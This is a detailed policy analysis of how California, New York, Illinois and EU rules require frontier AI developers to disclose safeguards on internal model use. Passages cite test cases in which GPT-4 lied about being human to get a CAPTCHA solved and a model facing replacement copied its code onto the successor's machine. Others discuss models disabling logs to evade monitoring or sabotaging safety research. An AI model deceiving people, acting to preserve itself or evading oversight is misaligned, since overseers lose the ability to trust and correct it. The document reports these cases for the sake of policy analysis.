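# Legal requirements to disclose safeguards on AI developers' internal use of frontier models

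## What is internal use of a frontier model, and which laws ask about it?

Internal use of a frontier AI model is use by the developer's own staff or automated systems, whether or not customers can also use the model. A frontier model is, roughly, one of the largest general-purpose models of its time. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs internally for programming, research and building later models, often weeks or months before release.

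Four legal instruments address the risks of using frontier models internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the first duties under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start on 1 January 2027. The state laws work mainly through disclosure. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk and then follow that description. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York set no minimum standard for what the developer describes.

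California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all use the phrase "internal use" without defining it. Researchers, who mostly write "internal deployment", disagree about what it covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation, which excludes a model once customers get it, even if employees go on using a less restricted version. Delaney and colleagues also include released models that staff use with fewer filters, wider access or greater capabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model the developer uses for AI research, training data, evaluations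 or core infrastructure. The broader readings fit the statutes better, since all three acts refer to internal use of a developer's "frontier models" and do not limit the phrase to unreleased ones.

### How the in-house version can differ from the public one

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and add content filters and limits on use. Kwon and Casper explain that when a company uses a model internally, the users are its employees and it controls the environment, so it may accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. The extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with any request. Such models have a legitimate use in safety testing, because refusals can hide what a model can do. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, in a trial measuring how much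 it helped people with virology protocols.

Safeguards relaxed for internal use can also end up relaxed for other people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The filters were off for that traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic.

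Internal use also involves broader access. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface with limited permissions. An in-house model may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models, and the staff who use them, often have access to safety tests, security controls and model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A misbehaving model or a malicious employee could therefore do damage that no customer could.

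Developers may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Internal use can also begin before training has finished. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's own account of giving staff successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. A developer may also never release a model it uses internally. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unnamed "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which the company intended for internal use only. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic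 was already using it heavily.

Developers now depend on using their own models internally. In February 2026, Anthropic said it used Opus 4.6 heavily in-house for coding and data generation. By August, according to a news item carried by Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's production code. Anthropic estimated that this help had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that estimate because its tests no longer captured gains in ability. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. In July 2026, OpenAI staff also wrote about problems with the internal deployment of an unreleased model, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

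### Why legislators took an interest

Once a model is released, customers complain about its faults, and researchers, journalists and competitors look for more. A model used only inside the company produces no such outside evidence, so regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors sit on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

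That argument comes more from researchers than from statutes. The California legislature's findings are about transparency, public trust and catastrophic risk in general. They mention risk assessments of internal use only to explain that the public should not see them because the contents might threaten public safety.

SB 53 was a compromise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces it to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training began and annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 dropped both requirements. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that version with text very close to California's, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are mostly out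 of date. Illinois then followed the same template but restored the audit requirement.

### Which developers, models and risks the state laws cover

All three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The count includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The definition covers unreleased models too, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model.

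A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only this group has the heavier duties, including those specific to internal use. The revenue test suits companies that sell access to their models, but it can miss developers that only use their models internally. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and not have to publish a framework or send the state a summary of its internal risks, unless its affiliates had enough revenue to meet the threshold.

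Catastrophic risk also has the same meaning in the three acts. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it may arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, which is why harm from an unreleased model can qualify. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

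- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The enacted texts require both the casualty figure and one of the kinds of conduct, though some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, present them as alternatives.

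The term also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. For internal use, though, the "single incident" requirement may matter more than these exclusions. Delaney and colleagues worry about a model or an insider quietly corrupting safety research or the training of later models, with effects that accumulate over time. Such sabotage would meet the definition only if it could foreseeably lead to one large event of a listed kind.

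The EU Code deals with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

### Four routes out of the company

Under the state laws, information about a model's risks can reach people outside the company in four ways. The first is the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Internal use is one of ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

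The transparency report is also public, but frontier developers must publish one only when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore run its whole business on a new model indefinitely without publishing a report on it. Having contractors rate the model's answers during training probably does not trigger the requirement either.

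For a model in that position, the internal-use summary matters most. A large frontier developer must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The agency receives the summary in confidence, and all three states exempt it from their public records laws.

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers of any size to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Each state's reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

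Signatories of the EU Code accept roughly similar duties: a safety and security framework, a Model Report for each model, and reports of serious incidents. The Model Report is due when the developer places the model on the market. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers models that stay in-house.

| Instrument | Legal force | Adopted | Duties start | Receiving authority |
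|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding, in force | Signed 29 September 2025 | All four routes: 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding, not yet in force | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | All four routes: 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Binding, not yet in force | Signed 6 July 2026 | Transparency report, internal-use summary and incident report: 1 January 2027. Framework and annual audit: 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
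| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Published 10 July 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models: 2 August 2025 | European AI Office |

SB 53 contains no start date, so the one above comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York signing dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the EU dates come from Kwon and Casper. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 6 July as the date the Illinois governor signed, but Latham & Watkins gives 7 July.

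Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The other duties, including transparency and incident reports, carry no separate date and so begin with the act, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as saying that they also wait until 2028. Throughout 2027, a large developer releasing a model must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. Most developers in that position will already have one, because California has required it since January 2026.

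## What must developers publish under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which covers all their frontier models, and a transparency report for each model they release. California's rules on both documents are in section 22757.12, which SB 53 added to the state's Business and Professions Code. New York and Illinois copied most of that section word for word.

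### What the framework must cover about internal use

California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, with no exception for unreleased ones, and describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, four of which relate most directly to internal use.

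Paragraph (a)(10), which covers only internal use, requires the developer to describe how it approaches assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing ...". Such mechanisms might include logs of a model's actions, software that flags suspicious behaviour, and human approval of important steps. A model could evade them by switching off a log or disguising what a piece of code does.

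*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives examples of models evading human control in tests. GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that screens out bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision when the worker asked whether it was a bot. In another experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. The committee noted that these incidents occurred in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the size of the risk.

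Paragraph (a)(10) covers circumvention as only one example. It also covers risks from people, such as an employee who uses a helpful-only model to plan a biological attack. It does not cover harm too small to count as catastrophic, so a developer need not explain how it would deal with an AI agent that deleted a week of its engineers' work.

Under paragraph (a)(4), a developer must review its risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations before it releases a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and its framework must describe how it does so. Extensive internal use therefore becomes a decision point comparable to release. Without this paragraph, a developer could describe only an annual review of internal risks, with no check before staff start relying on a new model.

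The act does not define "extensively", so each developer can decide when its internal use reaches that level. A trial by a few engineers presumably falls outside (a)(4), although (a)(10) applies to internal use on any scale. A company that widened access gradually might never specifically decide to use the model extensively.

Under (a)(7), the framework must describe cybersecurity practices that secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A framework that covered only outside hackers would be incomplete, because employees can also steal or alter weights. Someone who altered them could remove a model's refusals or build in hidden behaviour. "Unreleased" probably describes the weights rather than the model, so (a)(7) would apply both before and after launch if a developer sells access to the model over the internet but keeps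 the weights to itself, as many do.

Paragraph (a)(9) requires the developer to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its other processes. For internal use, that could mean explaining who approves wider access to a new model and who checks that staff follow the rules. The developer does not have to name a responsible executive. Paragraph (a)(5) requires the developer to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and mitigations. This applies equally to in-house and released models, but it does not require the developer to hire anyone.

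### A description of method, with no minimum safeguard

The framework only has to describe how a developer "approaches" these topics, so the developer does not have to adopt any particular safeguard, reach any particular level of safety or report what its assessments found. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

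The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply by disclosing that it does very little. The enacted text may be slightly stricter, because it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no protocol for internal use would arguably not meet that definition, but one with a weak protocol would.

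Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also conclude that the act sets no standards or methods. But their summary goes further than the text in saying that the framework must explain why the company believes its assessments and mitigations are adequate before it uses a model extensively in-house. Paragraph (a)(4) requires only a description of how the developer reviews adequacy. A company could describe its review procedure in full without giving an opinion on the safeguards for any specific model.

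*Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply.

Suppose a developer lets some staff use a helpful-only model. Its framework could describe its approach to managing the risk by stating that a committee approves access requests and that the security team monitors use. The developer would not have to disclose how many people have access or whether the monitoring has ever detected misuse.

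### How the duty to comply makes the framework binding

Several developers published frameworks of this kind before any law required them. In its findings, the legislature described this as a voluntary industry practice and said that not all developers reported enough. SB 53 made it a legal duty and also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty against a large developer that does not comply. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, described this approach as the basis of the bill in July 2025. She said developers would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them".

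In a voluntary policy, the sentence "Our security team reviews the logs of every internal AI agent within 24 hours" describes company practice. In a framework under SB 53, it becomes an obligation, and a backlog of unread logs could be a violation. The developer could avoid the problem by writing "We monitor internal use in proportion to the risk" instead. Almost any level of monitoring would fit that sentence, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach.

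The duty to comply can therefore reward vague drafting. A developer that does a great deal but promises little is legally safer than one that makes precise promises and occasionally misses them. Lawyers reviewing a draft have a reason to remove numbers, deadlines and words such as "every", but outside readers need these details to judge the safeguards.

SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A vague statement could be misleading if it implied protection that did not exist. However, vague statements can also be accurate, and California doesn't require any particular degree of precision.

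Singer and Phillips-Robins describe SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. One argument for this flexibility is that methods for monitoring AI agents are changing quickly, so a safeguard written into statute in 2025 might already be obsolete. Its weakness is that developers decide how soon the requirements become specific.

### Changing the framework

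SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks annually but to update them only "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If a developer makes a "material" modification, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and section 22757.12 does not require any agency to approve the change.

A developer can therefore drop an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons. This still constrains developers, since anyone can compare the old and new versions and criticise the reasons. For internal use, however, the criticism may come late, because a developer has 30 days after relaxing a safeguard in its framework to tell the public. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and a 30-day delay would have covered most of that time. SB 53 also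 leaves unclear which version binds the developer between the modification and its publication.

### Redactions

The developer may redact its published framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

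Developers could easily justify redacting details about internal safeguards on these grounds. A precise account of how a company monitors its AI agents might help an intruder avoid detection, and an account of what those agents do might reveal research methods to competitors. Redactions must be "necessary", which is a strict standard, but the developer is the first to judge whether they meet it. Section 22757.12 gives no agency the right to see the unredacted version on request.

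The redaction rule also applies only to information the developer has put in the document. If a framework never mentions how many employees can use a helpful-only model, the developer has nothing to redact and does not have to explain the omission. General wording therefore protects the developer from awkward redactions and from penalties for non-compliance.

### Why a model that stays in-house needs no transparency report

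A frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a model, and its own internal use of the model does not count as deployment.

The basic contents of the report suit a product launch. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarise:

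- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model under the framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps they took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model.

These summaries of risk assessments and results would also be informative about an in-house model, and legislators considered making developers publish something similar. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines the August 2025 bill and lists a separate provision, 22757.12(d), on "Internal use assessment publication". By the Assembly committee's hearing on 11 September, legislators had removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. The committee listed this among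 the changes made to address opponents' concerns. In the enacted law, 22757.12(d) requires developers to send those confidential summaries, so commentary on the August version describes a different rule under the same number.

Developers also have some control over when a modified model needs a new report. Under (a)(6), the framework must describe how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require one. Even a complete overhaul needs no report while the new version stays inside the company, so a developer could release a model and keep training it for its own researchers without publishing another report until it gave the improved version to customers.

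### Must the report on a released model cover earlier internal use?

SB 53 does not make clear whether the transparency report for a released model must summarise an assessment the developer made before using the model internally. For example, a developer might assess under its framework whether a new model could evade monitoring and cause a catastrophe, then use the model internally for two months before releasing it.

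The wording of the transparency report provision suggests that the report must cover risks from internal use. The report has to summarise "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" conducted under the framework. The framework must cover the assessment of internal use, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. The provision does not limit the summaries to risks that begin at release. The duty to summarise "other steps" taken to fulfil the framework might also cover the review that preceded extensive internal use.

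Gluck takes this broad view, writing that the transparency report must summarize any catastrophic risk assessment stemming from internal use. However, Gluck's chart puts the separate duty to send confidential summaries to the state in the same row as the transparency report. Gluck may have conflated the two duties, so the comment is weak support for the broad view.

The rest of the act suggests the opposite. SB 53 has a dedicated channel for assessments of internal use, requires the state to restrict access to what it receives, and exempts those reports from the public records law. It would be odd for the legislature to protect a summary this way and then require the developer to publish much the same information when it released the model. Legislators also deliberately removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure during the bill's passage.

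Neither point is conclusive. The committee described the removed requirement as covering "models that developers use for internal purposes", which could mean models that stay in-house. The confidentiality rules restrict what the state may do with its copy, but they do not prevent a developer from publishing the same facts. The developer could redact any dangerous details.

A difference in wording may reconcile the provisions. The transparency report covers risks from "the frontier model" that the developer is releasing, while the confidential summary covers internal use of "its frontier models" in general. The report would then include an earlier assessment of that model but not a company-wide assessment of how staff use AI. This seems the best reading of the text, although a court that gave more weight to the legislative history could reject it.

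Even under this reading, the public might learn little. A summary can be short, and a developer could assess internal risks for the company as a whole rather than model by model. New York and Illinois use the same wording for this part of the report, so the same uncertainty applies to their laws.

### Where New York's requirements differ

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contains the RAISE Act. It lists the same ten topics as California's law, including the references to circumventing oversight and to using a model "extensively internally". But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the topics, whereas a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them.

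Lawyers and analysts have mostly treated the two as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks identical. Gluck suggests that "handles" may signal a slightly greater expectation that developers put their processes into practice, but thinks the difference may not be substantive. The more important change is the phrase "in detail", which Gluck's quotation of the New York text leaves out. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document". A framework with one general sentence on internal use might not comply, even if the developer followed that sentence perfectly. The act does not define how much detail is enough.

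New York's requirement for detail could also affect what developers publish for California and Illinois. If a company publishes one framework for all three states, it will have to include enough detail for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three acts together create a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country.

New York's regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, can also add to the public duties. It may make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. They do not mention internal safeguards, but the list is open-ended. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes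 that California's act does not grant similar rulemaking power.

The New York act is narrower in territory because it applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A major commercial model will almost always meet this test once it is on sale. An unreleased model might not, if the company trained it outside New York and only staff in California used it. If employees in a New York office used it, the act would probably apply. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state law does not apply outside the state.

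### Where Illinois's requirements differ

The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording for the framework, including the word "approaches". Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the act takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting in January 2027. This supports the view that transparency reports are due a year before frameworks.

Illinois requires large developers to provide the transparency report's risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Outsiders could use software to compare summaries across companies and over time. The rule changes only the format, so it does not require developers to disclose anything more about internal use.

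Illinois also defines deployment slightly more narrowly. In California and New York, giving a third party access to a model doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois adds "researching" the model to these purposes. A university could therefore study an unreleased model without triggering a report in Illinois. The same access would trigger a report in California unless the research counted as evaluation.

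Illinois would let a developer comply with the act by meeting a federal standard that the state had designated as equivalent. The federal standard would have to require independent audits, among other things. California and New York have similar arrangements, but only for reporting incidents. In Illinois, the federal standard could also replace the state's requirements for the framework and the transparency report.

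New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This duty does not depend on release, so it can apply to a company that keeps its models in-house. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statements cover details such as company names, addresses and ownership, and the acts do not require them to include anything about safeguards.

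### How New York stopped counting internal use as deployment

New York originally took a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties. A developer's own use therefore counted as deployment unless it was for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law.

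Using a new model to write ordinary company software would have counted as deploying it. Using one model to help build its successor would probably have counted too, because the exception for training and development covered only the model itself, while the exception for evaluation extended to "other frontier models".

Under this definition, the 2025 text's rules on deployment applied to a company's own use of an unreleased model. Before deploying a model, the developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol that described reasonable protections against critical harm, the text's term for large-scale death, injury or damage. It also had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk.

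The 2026 amendment changed both the definition and the duties.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own use | Counted as deployment, with exceptions | Does not count as deployment |
| Public document | Safety and security protocol, due before deployment | Framework covering all frontier models, plus a transparency report at deployment |
| Required safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | No minimum; the developer must follow its own framework |
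| Ban on unsafe deployment | Yes | No |
| Internal use as a topic | Not listed separately | Framework must cover it in detail |
| State access to redacted material | On request, except where federal law required redaction | No equivalent in the publication rules |

The amendment removed New York's general obligation to use appropriate safeguards internally, but it increased transparency in some respects. The 2025 protocol had to describe testing procedures and cybersecurity, but it did not have to discuss internal use as a separate subject. The amended act requires the framework to do so by describing how the developer handles internal risks, and it adds the periodic confidential summaries.

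Cooley writes that the original act required annual independent audits and protected employees who raised safety concerns. The bill that the legislature passed, S6953-B, has neither provision, so Cooley may have been describing an earlier draft.

New York's original wording, which treated a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, seems to have been in force on paper for just over a week. The 2025 act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 counting from Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on 19 December. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers would amend the act. The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027, but she did not sign it until 27 March.

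## What do developers tell state governments in confidence?

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, but it may have to tell the state about the model's risks privately. SB 53 (section 22757.12(d)) requires each large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models.

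The duty also covers released models that staff still use. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it more narrowly at a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee in September 2025. He spoke of models that companies used internally but had not deployed, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets "another reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing. SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. It also doesn't require a summary when a developer's staff start using a new model, so a developer that files quarterly could use one for several weeks before its next summary is due.

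SB 53 lists four items that an incident report must include, such as the date and a short description, but has no such list for the summaries. A developer need not name the models in use, say how many staff have access or describe its safeguards, unless a fair summary of its assessment would have to include those details. The redaction rules cover only documents that developers publish, so a developer could leave a sensitive detail out of a summary without telling Cal OES.

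### Does the law require an assessment at all?

Section 22757.12(d) requires developers to "transmit" a summary of "any assessment", which can mean only those assessments that exist. It doesn't require them to carry one out. A developer that made no assessment during a quarter would have nothing to summarise, and SB 53 doesn't require it to tell Cal OES so. If a developer sent nothing, Cal OES could not tell whether it had made no assessment or had broken the law.

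A developer has a duty to carry out assessments only if its own framework creates one. If the framework requires an assessment every quarter, the developer would breach it by skipping one, and would have something to summarise for the state after each assessment it completed. If the framework requires an assessment only "when significant new risks emerge", the developer might lawfully send the state nothing for a year.

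Two arguments support a stricter reading. A default of every three months makes little sense unless legislators expected frequent assessments, and Wiener called them "regular risk assessments" at the hearing. A framework that never provided for assessing internal use would also arguably be unlawful. But neither argument shows how often a developer must assess its internal use, or how thoroughly.

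In another respect, "any assessment" is broad, because section 22757.12(d) is not limited to assessments that the developer conducted under its framework, as the public transparency report is. Suppose a security team ran a one-off study of whether a coding agent could switch off its own logging and go on to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to summarise that study for Cal OES even if its framework had not called for it.

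A developer might also argue that it need not report a reassuring assessment. Catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a company that found no such risk could say it had no assessment "of catastrophic risk" to report. The provision on the filing channel suggests that these assessments must be reported too, because it refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk. This reading is also more sensible, because under the narrower one Cal OES would hear only from companies that had concluded their own internal use was dangerous.

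### How the assessments became confidential

Two months before SB 53 passed, a draft of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office dated 9 July 2025, said companies would have to publish their risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public understand and prepare for the most serious risks, which might emerge well before a model's release.

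The amendments of 5 September, which made the assessments confidential, also changed several related provisions.

| | Bill as of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of any such assessment |
| Who receives it | The public, on the developer's website | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Schedule | A number of days chosen by the developer and published in its safety protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule sent to Cal OES |
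| Sensitive details | Redactions allowed, with an explanation | No redaction rules |
| Public description of method | "Testing procedures" for internal risks, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" assessing and managing them |
| Scale of harm | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

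The enacted law is stricter about timing, since the July bill set no default interval and did not require the developer's schedule to be reasonable. On most other points, the enacted law requires less. The July bill required developers to describe their tests for internal risks, which implied that they would run such tests. The change to "a single incident" also matters for internal use, because the phrase "course of conduct" might have covered gradual sabotage of safety research.

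In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "holistic transparency framework" that would provide insight and scrutiny from initial training onwards. In its September analysis, the committee expected "some insight and scrutiny". It repeated that serious risks might emerge before release but no longer mentioned helping the public prepare.

The public record doesn't show which of the bill's opponents, if any, asked for confidentiality. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and with stakeholders. He did not attribute any change to a particular party. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.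 That is consistent with companies having asked for confidentiality but doesn't establish it.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected, writing that reporting every three months was unnecessary. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from Cal OES, so the requirement could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards". Anthropic supported the bill and listed the confidential summaries among its provisions.

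Supporters gave two reasons for secrecy. At the hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that it had built-in protections, such as the right to redact trade secrets and the confidential route for internal models. This suggests he saw confidentiality partly as a protection for business.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits public access to government records. In section 6 of SB 53, the California State Legislature justified the bill's limits on public safety grounds and did not mention trade secrets. It found that incident reports, assessments of internal risks and employees' reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident.

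This finding is a weak justification for keeping entire summaries secret. Some details could clearly be dangerous to publish, but the same is true of published frameworks, for which SB 53 relies on redaction. The Legislature did not explain why redaction would be inadequate for internal-use assessments, although the July bill had assumed it would be adequate.

### Who may read a summary

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports about internal use to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". SB 53 also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, the law that journalists and the public use to request state documents.

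The state does not have to publish an aggregated version of the internal-use summaries either. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Neither annual report has to cover internal-use summaries or include the number Cal OES received.

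Other parts of government may not see the internal-use summaries. Section 22757.13(e) allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention the summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because SB 53's public-records exemption mentions all three kinds of document together.

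The enacted law mentions only incident reports and employees' reports in this power, but some descriptions of it are broader. In one passage of its September analysis, the Assembly committee wrote that Cal OES could share "reports" with the governor, state departments or the Legislature, without specifying which reports. Read alone, that passage could include the summaries, but the committee's list of the bill's provisions includes only the same two kinds of report as the law.

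If an employee told the Attorney General that an internal model was evading oversight, the Attorney General could forward the report to the federal government. But SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to forward a developer's summary describing the same problem.

The Attorney General's access is less clear. The office can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to send a compliant summary, but it would have difficulty doing so without seeing what the developer sent. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without limiting the word to Cal OES staff, so a state lawyer investigating a possible violation would have a good argument for access. A legislator who wanted to know how the industry was managing internal risks would have a weaker argument.

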